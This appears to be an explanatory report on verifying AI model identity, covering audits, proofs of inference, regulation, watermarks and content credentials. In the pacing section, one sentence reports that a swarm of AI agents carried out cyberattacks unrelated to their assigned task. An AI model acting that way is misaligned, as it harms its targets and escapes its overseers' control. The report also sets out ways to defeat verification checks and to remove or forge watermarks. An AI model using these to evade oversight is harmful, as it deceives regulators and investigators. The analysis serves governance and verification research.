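An auditor can follow the four steps only if the provider cooperates, and cooperation is mostly voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that a few developers give outsiders access under confidential contracts. Most assessments cover a system at a single point in time, and companies often update their systems without giving evaluators access to the new version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and the paper counts that review among the first audits at AAL-1.

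The companies describe outside assessment as one part of their own safety process. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can confirm claims and supply missing expertise "in appropriate contexts". Under that approach, the developer largely decides which contexts those are.

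At AAL-1, an evaluator can typically query several versions of a model, see the scores it gives to possible tokens, and switch off its safety classifiers. Some of the most useful tests use a model that the public will never get. For example, evaluators may test a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses requests, to find out how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed. If this version's weights differ from the product's, it needs a separate commitment. FlashProve cannot show that the developer made one version from the other, so the evaluator has to trust the developer about how they are related.

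Guidance for evaluators has become more detailed. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the guidance covers tests that score answers without direct human judgement, often using another language model as the judge.

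The judge's identity then matters too. If the evaluator rents the judge from a provider that updates it without notice, scores may change even though the tested model has not. Proofs could also help here, because a judge's verdict is often a single word such as "correct", and the evaluator already has the full input.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to repeat their tests where possible. A commitment is more useful for this than a product name, because another evaluator could use it a year later to check whether the provider was still offering the same weights. If the weights had changed, comparing the two sets of results would be unfair.

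Reports already have to include similar details under AEF-1, which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. AEF-1 covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the test, limits on access and restrictions on publication. It also prohibits payment that depends on the results.

Secure computing environments could give evaluators deeper access without exposing a company's secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using protected areas on Nvidia H100 chips to keep the model hidden from the evaluator and the test questions hidden from the company. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. A FlashProve proof doesn't need a protected chip, but the provider sees the questions.

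Sampling live traffic would require the provider to cooperate for much longer than most evaluators can expect today. The provider would have to publish its log every day, keep the old weights and make proofs for months after the report appeared. An auditor would probably have to write these terms into the contract before testing began.

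## What could regulators do with proofs of inference?

An auditor depends on a contract to get logs and proofs from a provider, but a government could require providers by law to supply them. Anthropic suggests that governments might use proofs to enforce a list of approved models, to check that chips are not training new models, or to confirm that a company searched its software for security holes.

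### A list of approved models

Suppose a country allows chatbots to give medical advice only if they run on an approved model, and its regulator has approved three. When the regulator tested each model, it also asked for proofs of the test answers, to be sure that the model's commitment belonged to the model it was testing. The regulator publishes the commitments, and every provider has to prove that each reply in a random sample came from a model matching one of them.

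Each proof shows that an approved model gives a particular reply, but the rule is that no other model gives any reply, across everything the provider runs. Sampling is evidence of compliance only for the services the regulator knows about. A provider could submit valid proofs for the approved model on its public website while running an unapproved one for a few hospitals, under a separate contract and with a separate log that it never mentions.

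The regulator would also have to keep updating the list, because any change to a model's weights changes its commitment. If a provider fine-tunes its model to stop it from recommending a dangerous dose, the corrected model is not on the list. Until the regulator has tested the new version, the provider has to serve the one it knows is faulty, shut down the service or break the law. A workable rule would probably let a provider register an urgent replacement immediately and have it tested afterwards. The rule would also have to deal with versions that customers have fine-tuned, since a list of three commitments excludes them all.

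Each commitment covers a limited number of proofs, so the regulator would sometimes have to confirm that a new commitment contains the same weights as the old one. An inspector could do this on the provider's premises by repeating the 39-minute setup with the weights and the secret random numbers. But an inspector with that much access would have little need for FlashProve during the visit, because it would be quicker to compare a hash of the files on the servers with a hash of the tested model. Zero knowledge is most useful between inspections, or where the law gives the regulator no right to see the weights.

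Regulators can't use proofs of inference to control a model whose weights are public, because people can download it and run it themselves, with no provider to question.

### Are the chips running models or training them?

The second use comes from proposals to slow AI development, some of which would require companies to use their hardware for inference and not for training stronger models. According to FlashProve, Anthropic has suggested that a regulator could ask a company for proofs covering a certain period, but these can't rule out that the company was also training models during that time.

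Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes the aim of such verification as establishing that monitored computers run only inference from permitted models. A regulator would therefore need to know how each chip was used throughout. Anthropic's measurements imply that vLLM running Llama 4 Maverick can read about 7,900 tokens a second per H100, or 28 million an hour. Proving an hour's tokens would take one H100 three days, so the regulator would have to check a sample from the company's log.

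Suppose the log contains 28 million tokens for every hour that each chip was switched on, which the regulator thinks is the most a chip can produce, and the whole sample passes. The company could still have used the chips for other work if its software is faster than the regulator thinks. If it is 25% faster, the company can fill the log in four-fifths of the time and train a model in the rest.

Caching is a bigger loophole, because when many requests begin with the same text, a server can process that text once and reuse the result. If 900 of the 1,024 tokens in each request are the same, the company does only about 12% of the work a regulator would estimate from the log. Each proof would still be valid, because it concerns what the model computes for an input, not how long the server took.

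A company could also compute the replies in one building and train a model in another, since the proofs don't show which chips produced the replies.

Even a fully accurate log might not show what the regulator wants to know, because companies use inference to develop new models. A model can write training examples for its successor, or work as an agent that designs and runs experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt many tasks, and the developer then adjusts its weights to favour the successful attempts. If the regulator permits only a few commitments, attempts by the adjusted model will fail the check, but a company can still collect a permitted model's replies and use them to train another model elsewhere.

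A regulator would therefore need physical evidence as well. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes sensors that measure a data centre's power consumption to distinguish broad types of work. Their readings are imprecise, but this can be an advantage because they reveal fewer trade secrets. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposes testing what is in a computer's memory. For example, an inspector could fill the spare memory with random data, leaving little room for the extra data that training needs, then demand parts of the random data back at short notice to check that it is still there.

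Lui supports work on inference-only verification but warns against relying on it alone. The main alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum amount of computation. This is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

### Proof of an unsuccessful search

A proof that a model used a million tokens to check a patch and found no security hole may show that the company took care, but it is much weaker evidence that the patch is safe.

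A clean search result is stronger evidence that a patch has no serious hole if the search is good at finding such holes. Suppose one patch in ten contains a serious hole. If the search finds 70% of them, a clean result lowers the chance that this patch has one from 10% to about 3%. If the search finds only 20%, the chance falls to about 8%. The proofs would look equally good in both cases, so the regulator would have to measure the detection rate by running the same search on patches with known holes.

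A company could also repeat the search until it got the result it wanted, then publish only that one. If each search independently has a 70% chance of finding the hole, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five searches will miss it. To prevent this selective reporting, the regulator could choose the model and the prompts in advance and require greedy decoding, so that repeating the search would give the same answer.

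The regulator would at least see the prompts, because they are part of the statement that the company proves. It would notice if the company had asked the model to check only the spelling of the comments. But it would also see the patch, which a company might want to keep secret until its customers had installed it.

At present, FlashProve would make the search worse. Its limit of 1,024 tokens leaves room for perhaps a hundred lines of code, but many serious holes come from interactions between distant parts of a program. If replies took up about a third of each window, as in Anthropic's test, a million reply tokens would need around 2,750 proofs. These would total about 52 gigabytes and take 13 hours to check.

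### The law in December 2026

None of the published rules in the table requires a cryptographic proof of which model a company runs.

| Rule | Status | Does it require the exact model version? | Does it mention cryptographic proof of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework for reviewing models before release | Voluntary; text not public | Unknown | Unknown |
| US export-control action against Anthropic | Began 12 June 2026; models restored 1 July | It applied to particular models | None reported |
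| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Documentation for each model, but no fingerprint of its weights | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028, under amendments agreed in May 2026 | The system's version, in its documentation | No |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A new report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | No |
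| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much like SB 53 | No |

The US framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order tells national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a process through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. The government can get access to such a model up to 30 days before its release. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

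A developer may keep adjusting a model while officials test it. If the developer filed a commitment to the model's weights at the start of the 30 days, officials could later check whether the released model had the same weights. If the weights differed, officials would still have to find out whether the difference mattered.

Proofs would have been less useful in the disputes that followed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) calls "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models until 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

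Both restrictions depended on who the customer was as well as which model replied, and a FlashProve proof doesn't identify the customer. The main dispute was also over whether the government should have intervened at all. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary", and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* presents the order as part of a style of government based on broad executive discretion. A list of commitments can show which models the government has approved, but not its reasons for approving them.

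The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring something like a commitment. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, including their architecture and number of weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds a form on which developers provide evidence of the model's authenticity where available, such as a secure hash if they distribute the model's files or a web address if they offer it as a service. A web address doesn't identify the weights behind the service. A FlashProve commitment could fill that gap without any change to the Act.

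The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of such models have to assess their risks and report serious incidents. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this threshold relies on companies' own reports. A proof of inference would not verify those reports, because it doesn't show how much computation went into training. The European Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, so it may not need a technique designed for verifiers who can't inspect the model.

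High-risk systems include many that companies use for recruitment and credit scoring. Their providers will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. A commitment to the weights made before the incident would help investigators confirm that they had received the original weights. A recital in the Act mentions cryptographic methods, but as a way to mark AI-generated content.

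California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A change in the commitment would show that the weights were different, but lawyers could still argue about whether the modification was substantial. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline for reporting incidents will be 72 hours.

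SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company claimed that its published safety tests applied to the model it was serving, proofs could provide evidence for or against the claim. But the largest developers must also summarize for California the risks of using their models internally, and proofs about replies to customers would not cover that use.

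### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should be slower (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, which has made progress much faster, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their assigned task.

Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step in making these commitments verifiable and compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, so the plan relies mainly on people to check what companies do. *Progress on provable inference for large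 language models* also gives proofs a modest role, saying they "could contribute to a toolkit" for checking compliance.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. FlashProve could not confirm this delay, because it can prove that a calculation gives a certain result but not that a company has refrained from doing another one. An evaluator with access to the company's job schedules would be much better placed to check.

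Proofs would fit some pacing rules better, especially those that depend on which model a company uses. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a rule that would let companies use only models of a certain age for AI research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that companies file a hash of a new model's weights with an auditor, then wait before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The required wait would be 10 days at first and perhaps eventually 90.

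With a FlashProve commitment instead of an ordinary hash, the auditor could pick replies from the company's internal logs and ask for proofs that they came from weights old enough to use. An ordinary hash identifies the weights file but can't link it to a reply unless someone reruns the model. The current prototype couldn't produce these proofs because it handles at most 1,024 tokens, and research agents routinely work with far more at a time. An embedded evaluator might also be able to rerun the model, which would make a proof unnecessary.

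Another proposal would cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. The purpose of the work matters more here than which model did it, since the same weights may serve both customers and researchers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for companies to report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and outside customers, and for third-party auditors to check the reports. A proof of inference could support the reported figure for customers only if the auditor could also confirm that the customers were real.

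OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In principle, a company could prove the perplexity of a committed model, although FlashProve currently proves only which token ranks highest or passes a looser test. But the company would choose which model to show. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so a correct proof of its perplexity would make it seem less capable than it was.

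### Agreements between rival countries

The advantage of zero-knowledge proofs is clearest between countries, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other inspect its companies' weights. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Others might accept more risk or expect safety research to move faster. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) also argues that a slowdown by one country alone would not work, and surveys ways the US and China could check on each other.

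These tools are not yet ready to deploy. If countries agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. Better verification would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, which would make a pause less expensive and so perhaps easier to agree on.

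A proof system for training could cover what FlashProve leaves out. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose one in which a company first publishes Merkle roots for its training data, architecture and starting weights. During training, the company publishes further roots for intermediate results, while the auditor's device records the traffic between the computers. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the company repeats the calculation for each one and proves that it matches both the published roots and the recorded traffic. Without the device, a company could invent a consistent set of records for training that never happened.

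The proposal would handle the floating-point arithmetic that chips use, so it would not need an integer model. Nobody has built the system yet, but the team estimates that the extra work during a $100 million training run would cost $2 million to $10 million, not counting the proofs. The team expects a working demonstration to take about three years and lists thirteen unsolved problems. The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which are important in the most advanced systems.

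Verification has a mixed record in arms control. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that international inspectors check nuclear material and declared chemical plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has never had a verification system. A country that controls its own data centres could also interfere with the equipment that produces the evidence. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary therefore says that evidence from hardware inside such a data centre is insufficient on its own, and that measurements from outside are likely to be harder to manipulate.

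### Who keeps the list?

An approved-model list is only as reliable as the organisation that keeps it. Websites depend on a similar arrangement, in which certificate authorities confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to a site. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates, including one for Google. The cryptography worked as designed, but browsers accepted the wrong keys. Browser makers now rely on public logs that let website owners look for certificates they never requested.

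A public log of commitments could work in the same way. If an official or an intruder added a commitment under a company's name, the company could notice and object. Nobody could change an old entry undetected if outsiders kept copies of the log's root. But competitors could see from a public log when a company had a new model ready, so companies might insist on filing commitments confidentially. Outsiders would then have to trust the registry much more.

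Unmonitored computers are a more difficult problem. Lifland argues that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on them. Faster or more secure proofs don't help with this, but they could reduce the number of inspectors needed at declared data centres, which would free inspectors to look for undeclared ones through chip sales, electricity use and whistleblowers. A regulator that can't afford both should probably find out where the chips are before paying for proofs.

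It also matters who designs the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is leading the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The same concern applies to FlashProve, because a law requiring its proofs could suit a company that already understood the system and could afford the extra chips, while a small firm hosting openly published models might struggle to comply.

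Regulators would not have to rely entirely on Anthropic, because FlashProve's code is open and anyone can check a proof without asking the company. Another option is VerInf, an earlier open-source system that has also produced a proof for Llama 4 Maverick, though far more slowly.

Open code makes it hard to hide a back door, but it doesn't stop a company from influencing which models need approval, how small a provider must be to be exempt, or what counts as research. Lawmakers could limit that influence by specifying what a proof must establish and how secure it must be, without naming a product. They could also pay a public body to maintain a verifier. Somebody would have to do this anyway, because Anthropic does not maintain FlashProve.

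## How do watermarks and content credentials compare?

Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to mark their models' output as AI-generated, though not to prove which weights produced it. Companies mostly comply with watermarks hidden in the content and with content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a file. Both add almost no overhead and are already part of services that millions of people use. They are meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, so they reveal much less about the model behind it than a FlashProve proof does.

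### Counting green tokens

In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a text watermark simple enough to follow by hand. It is now mainly of historical interest, but newer detectors work on the same principle.

Before the software picks a token, it combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into two random halves, the green list and the red list. The division changes with each token. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, then picks at random as usual. A common bonus multiplies the odds of picking a green token by about seven, which raises a 50% chance to 88%. The bonus has almost no effect where only one word makes sense.

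The detector uses the key to recreate the division at each position, then counts the green tokens. It needs the text but not the model or the prompt. In text written without the key, about half the tokens should be green.

Suppose a passage of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, where chance would give about 100. The usual test, which *LLM Output Watermarking and AI Content Provenance* sets out, divides the excess by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count normally varies:

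> *z* = (130 − 100) / √(200 × ½ × ½) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Unmarked text reaches a *z* of 4.2 only about once in 90,000 passages. The chance that a person wrote a passage with that score can be much higher, because it also depends on how many of the passages tested carry the watermark. Suppose a university checks a million essays and flags every essay with a *z* above 4, which unmarked text reaches about three times in 100,000. It will flag about 30 essays by mistake. If only 100 of the million carried the watermark and the detector caught them all, almost a quarter of the flagged students would be innocent.

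### Claude's watermark

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Google has used SynthID on Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. The green-list scheme makes some words more likely, which can slightly harm the writing. SynthID-Text avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness used to choose words.

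Suppose a model is continuing "The weather today was cold and", and gives "grey" a 60% chance and "overcast" a 40% chance. The software draws two candidates according to those chances, so it may draw the same word twice. The secret key and the preceding few words determine a value of 0 or 1 for each word. The software keeps the candidate with the higher value, or picks one at random if the values are equal.

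| Values from the key | How often | Chance that "grey" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both words have the same value | 1/2 | 60% |
| "grey" has 1, "overcast" has 0 | 1/4 | 84% |
| "grey" has 0, "overcast" has 1 | 1/4 | 36% |
| Average | | 60% |

Over many sentences, "grey" still appears 60% of the time, so readers don't notice the watermark. But the winning word has a value of 1 in 62% of cases instead of 50%, and a detector with the key can measure the excess.

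SynthID-Text runs a knockout tournament with several such rounds for every token, and the detector averages the values over all rounds and tokens. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on an Oxford research group's blog, compares each value in human writing to a fair coin toss. With 30 rounds per token, a 200-token text would give 6,000 values, and 3,164 ones instead of the expected 3,000 would again give a *z* of about 4.2. Anthropic has not said which settings it uses.

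The watermark depends on the model having more than one likely word to choose from. If "grey" had a 99% chance, the winning word would have a value of 1 in only 50.5% of cases. With a single round per token, a detector would need about 280 tokens to reach a *z* of 4 if each token were a 60–40 choice, but more than 160,000 if each were a 99–1 choice. This is why, as Anthropic explains, factual passages and computer code carry less of the watermark than other writing. A malicious line in a program or the one-word answer "Yes" would probably carry no usable mark.

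FlashProve's checks are most reliable when the provider uses greedy decoding, which leaves no choice of token and so rules out this kind of watermark. A provider that switched to greedy decoding to make its replies provable would need another way to meet its legal duty to mark them.

### What a hit or a miss means

Anthropic promised to watermark the output of every Claude model it launched from 2 August 2026, and has since extended the watermark to older models. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models. The watermark applies worldwide, both in Anthropic's own products and in supported models used through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

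Only some people can check for the watermark, because Anthropic offers the detector privately. It is available to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. A school could apply for access, but a parent who receives a suspicious letter can't paste it into a public website to check it.

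According to Anthropic, a hit indicates that Claude may have processed the text. It doesn't show that Claude was the original author, because people also use Claude to translate, summarise and correct their own work. A translation usually carries a strong mark, since Claude generated every word, even if all the ideas came from a person. If Claude corrected only the commas in an essay, a detector will probably find no mark. Somebody may also have added to or cut the text after Claude produced it.

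Failing to detect a watermark is even weaker evidence. The text may be too short, somebody may have paraphrased it, or it may come from a Claude model that had no watermark at the time. It may also come from another company's model. Gemini and Claude use related methods, but each company has its own key, so Claude's detector can't detect Gemini's watermark.

A hit doesn't identify the model version either. Anthropic says its key can only estimate "the likelihood this was partly written by Claude". An investigator can't use that estimate to tell whether a text came from Claude Opus 5 or Claude Haiku 5.5, and an auditor can't use it to find out whether Anthropic has changed a model since the last test.

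A company could give each version its own key, but detection would be somewhat less accurate. If a detector checked every text against 19 keys, each with a false-alarm rate of three in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 1,700. With a separate key for each of a million customers, almost any text would match some key by chance, unless the detector required a much stronger signal and therefore a longer text. Anthropic says its watermark carries nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation.

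### Editing, false alarms and forged marks

Anthropic does not give an error rate in either of its explanations. It expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word.

The green-list example shows why moderate editing matters more for short texts. Suppose a person rewrites half of the 200-token passage, and only half of the new words are green. The expected count falls from 130 to 115, and *z* falls from 4.2 to 2.1, a score that about one in 60 unmarked passages would reach. A 1,000-token article with the same mixture would still have a *z* of 4.7. Changing a word can also change whether the words after it count as green, so the actual drop in *z* is usually larger.

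Published tests give some idea of how well watermarks withstand deliberate attacks, though they mostly concern other schemes.

| What happened to the text | Result | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody marked it | False alarm about 3 times in 100,000, at *z* above 4 | Green list |
| Somebody translated it | Detection sometimes close to chance, in a 2024 study | Several, not Claude's |
| Attackers rewrote it to remove the mark | Nearly 100% success, in a 2025 study | Seven recent schemes |
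| Attackers put a false mark on human writing | More than 80% success, in a 2024 study | Schemes that experts had considered secure |

Every cites the translation result and reports that Google acknowledges translation weakens SynthID-Text. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University analysis, describes both attacks. Researchers at ETH Zurich carried out the forgery, spending less than $50 on queries to each model they attacked.

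These figures show that removing a watermark can be cheap for a determined attacker, though they don't measure Claude's watermark. Forged watermarks are the greater danger for an investigator. If a rival can make a threatening letter written by a human test positive, a positive result alone can't justify accusing the model's provider. Forging a FlashProve proof would require a flaw in the cryptography or the software.

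Watermark detection also requires trust in whoever runs the detector. Providers keep the key secret because anyone who had it could keep rewriting a text until the mark was no longer detectable, or write new text that carried the mark. An outsider who submits a suspicious text therefore has to trust the provider's answer, even if the provider would rather not be responsible for the text. In principle, the provider could publish a commitment to its watermark key and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each detection result. This proof would be much easier to produce than a proof of inference, since the detector doesn't run the model.

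### A signed record attached to a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard for content credentials. Its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that these credentials can help people find out whether a person or an AI system made a file, and whether someone has altered key information about it.

Suppose a model makes a picture of a flooded railway station. The provider adds a credential in four steps:

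1. Its software writes a list of statements, such as "an AI system made this picture", perhaps with the name of the provider and the time.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds this to the list.
3. It signs the list with the provider's private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the provider.
4. It stores everything in the picture file's metadata.

A newspaper that receives the file can check it with any compatible program. The program recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted organisations. It doesn't need a secret key or the provider's help.

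The signature covers both the statements and the hash. If somebody edits the picture to move the station clock, the hash no longer matches, and if they replace the provider's name, the signature check fails. But as with a signed receipt for a chat reply, a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the statements are true.

The signer can also ask an independent time-stamp authority to sign the time. C2PA (2025) keeps a list of authorities that checking programs can trust. This time stamp shows that the record existed by a certain time, which a FlashProve proof can't show.

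A credential can include the model's version, but it doesn't have to. Google Cloud signs images and videos from several Gemini models as Google LLC and lists the tool as "Google Media Processing Services". Those fields identify the company but not the model. Claude's credentials likewise record that Claude may have made or processed the file. Anthropic's free web page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads the credential in the user's browser without uploading the file.

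How editing affects a credential depends on the software. A compatible editor can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file keeps its history. An incompatible editor may change the picture but leave the old credential in place. The check then fails, so the newspaper at least knows that something changed.

Often, though, the whole credential is lost, because taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can remove the metadata. The newspaper then sees a picture without credentials, like most genuine photographs. Even if a credential reaches a social network, the network may not tell viewers about it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

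Forging a credential normally requires the signer's private key or a flaw in the signer's equipment. In September 2025, for example, Nikon suspended its image authentication service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that wasn't authentic. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued.

An image can carry both kinds of mark, which helps because a watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot that removes the credential, while the credential can hold details that a watermark has no room for. Google offers versions of SynthID for text, images, audio and video, and Android Authority reports that OpenAI also uses it for images. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would expand its use of both kinds of mark and released a public checking tool, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI Pushes AI Content Labeling with Credentials Standard and Verification Tool*.

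Content credentials are harder to use with plain text because it has no metadata to hold them. If somebody copies a chat reply into an email, no credential goes with it. A provider can attach one only if it puts the text in a suitable file, such as a PDF.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible.

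The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Those already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns these general words into instructions. Under the code, images, audio, video and documents need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and text of 200 tokens or fewer is exempt. Detection may be less reliable just above that threshold than in a long document, but providers still have to watermark the text.

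The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA's is the only one that meets the criteria. The code encourages providers to record the company, the AI system and the time, and they may also record the model's identifier and version number. It doesn't require evidence that the version number is correct, so a FlashProve commitment could be useful here. A provider could put a commitment to the model's weights in the credential, and an investigator with the logged input could later ask for a proof that those weights produced the content.

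The code's rules on detection would help investigators more directly. Providers must offer detection for free, though small providers may charge heavy users. Providers may restrict the text detector to experts while it remains less reliable. Anyone who checks a text can ask for a signed result containing the time and a hash of the text, and a court's expert could later compare that hash with the disputed text. A replacement detector must still recognise the old marks.

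The code is less useful for preserving the original request. It makes logging optional, limits it to outputs, and explicitly creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A provider can therefore follow the code fully and still delete the input that a FlashProve proof needs.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers and 266 had signed at least one part, according to the European Commission. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Commission explains that the law still applies to companies that haven't signed if they offer their systems in the EU, but they have to show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

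Signatures matter less once a company has published a model's weights. With text watermarks of the kind described here, software adds the watermark as it chooses each token, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can replace that software. A criminal can therefore use such a model to produce text with no watermark for detectors to find.

Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example by sharing one detector or using a common method for sending a text to the right company. At present, an investigator with a text of unknown origin may have to ask several companies one by one.

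### The three methods side by side

The table compares FlashProve with Claude's text watermark and with content credentials in general. The overhead for FlashProve is Pogorelec's figure, which is relative to prefill alone.

| | FlashProve proof | Claude's text watermark | Content credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Do these weights give this output for this input? | Did Claude probably help to write this text? | What did the signer record about this file? |
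| What the checker must hold | Commitment, full input, output and proof | The text, and the secret key or access to the detector | The file with its metadata, and a list of trusted issuers |
| Provider's cooperation | Needed for each proof, if the weights are private | Needed to add the mark and to detect it | Needed only to sign the file |
| Survival of edits | Covers the original tokens only | Survives copying and probably light edits, but not a full rewrite | Ordinary edits break the signature; screenshots remove the record |
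| Model version | Exact weights | Not identified | Optional, and on the signer's word |
| Privacy | Hides the weights, but the checker sees the whole input | Contains nothing about the user, but the detector receives the text | Depends on what the signer includes |
| Extra cost | 70 to 95 times the computing | Negligible | Negligible |
| Maturity | Research prototype | In use, with limited access to the detector | In use, with public checkers |

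FlashProve proofs and watermarks serve different purposes largely because edits affect them differently, as the row on edits shows. A FlashProve proof is most useful while somebody still has the original record. A watermark survives some edits, so it is useful for text whose original record is gone, but this tolerance also makes it less precise.

### One harmful text, from the log to social media

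Suppose a provider used all three methods, which no provider does today. A customer's software uses the provider's model to write a post for a parenting group. The model's 400-token reply recommends aspirin for a toddler with a fever. In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness.

At first the investigator has the response as the software received it and the provider's log, which contains the exact input. The whole exchange fits within FlashProve's limit, so the provider can prove which weights produce that reply from that input, using the looser check that covers every token.

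The watermark adds little at this stage because the log and the proof already show more. If 260 of the 400 tokens were green in the 2023 scheme, *z* would be 6, a score that unmarked text reaches about once in a billion passages. That would be strong evidence that the provider's models wrote the post. The response has no content credential because it is plain text. If the customer had asked for a poster, the image file could have carried a signed record of the provider and the time.

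The customer then publishes the post, and a parent copies it word for word to a social network. The new readers don't know where it came from, and nobody can use FlashProve without the prompt. The watermark is now the most useful of the three, because detecting it gives the investigator a provider to contact. The provider can search its log for the post, find the original request and make the proof.

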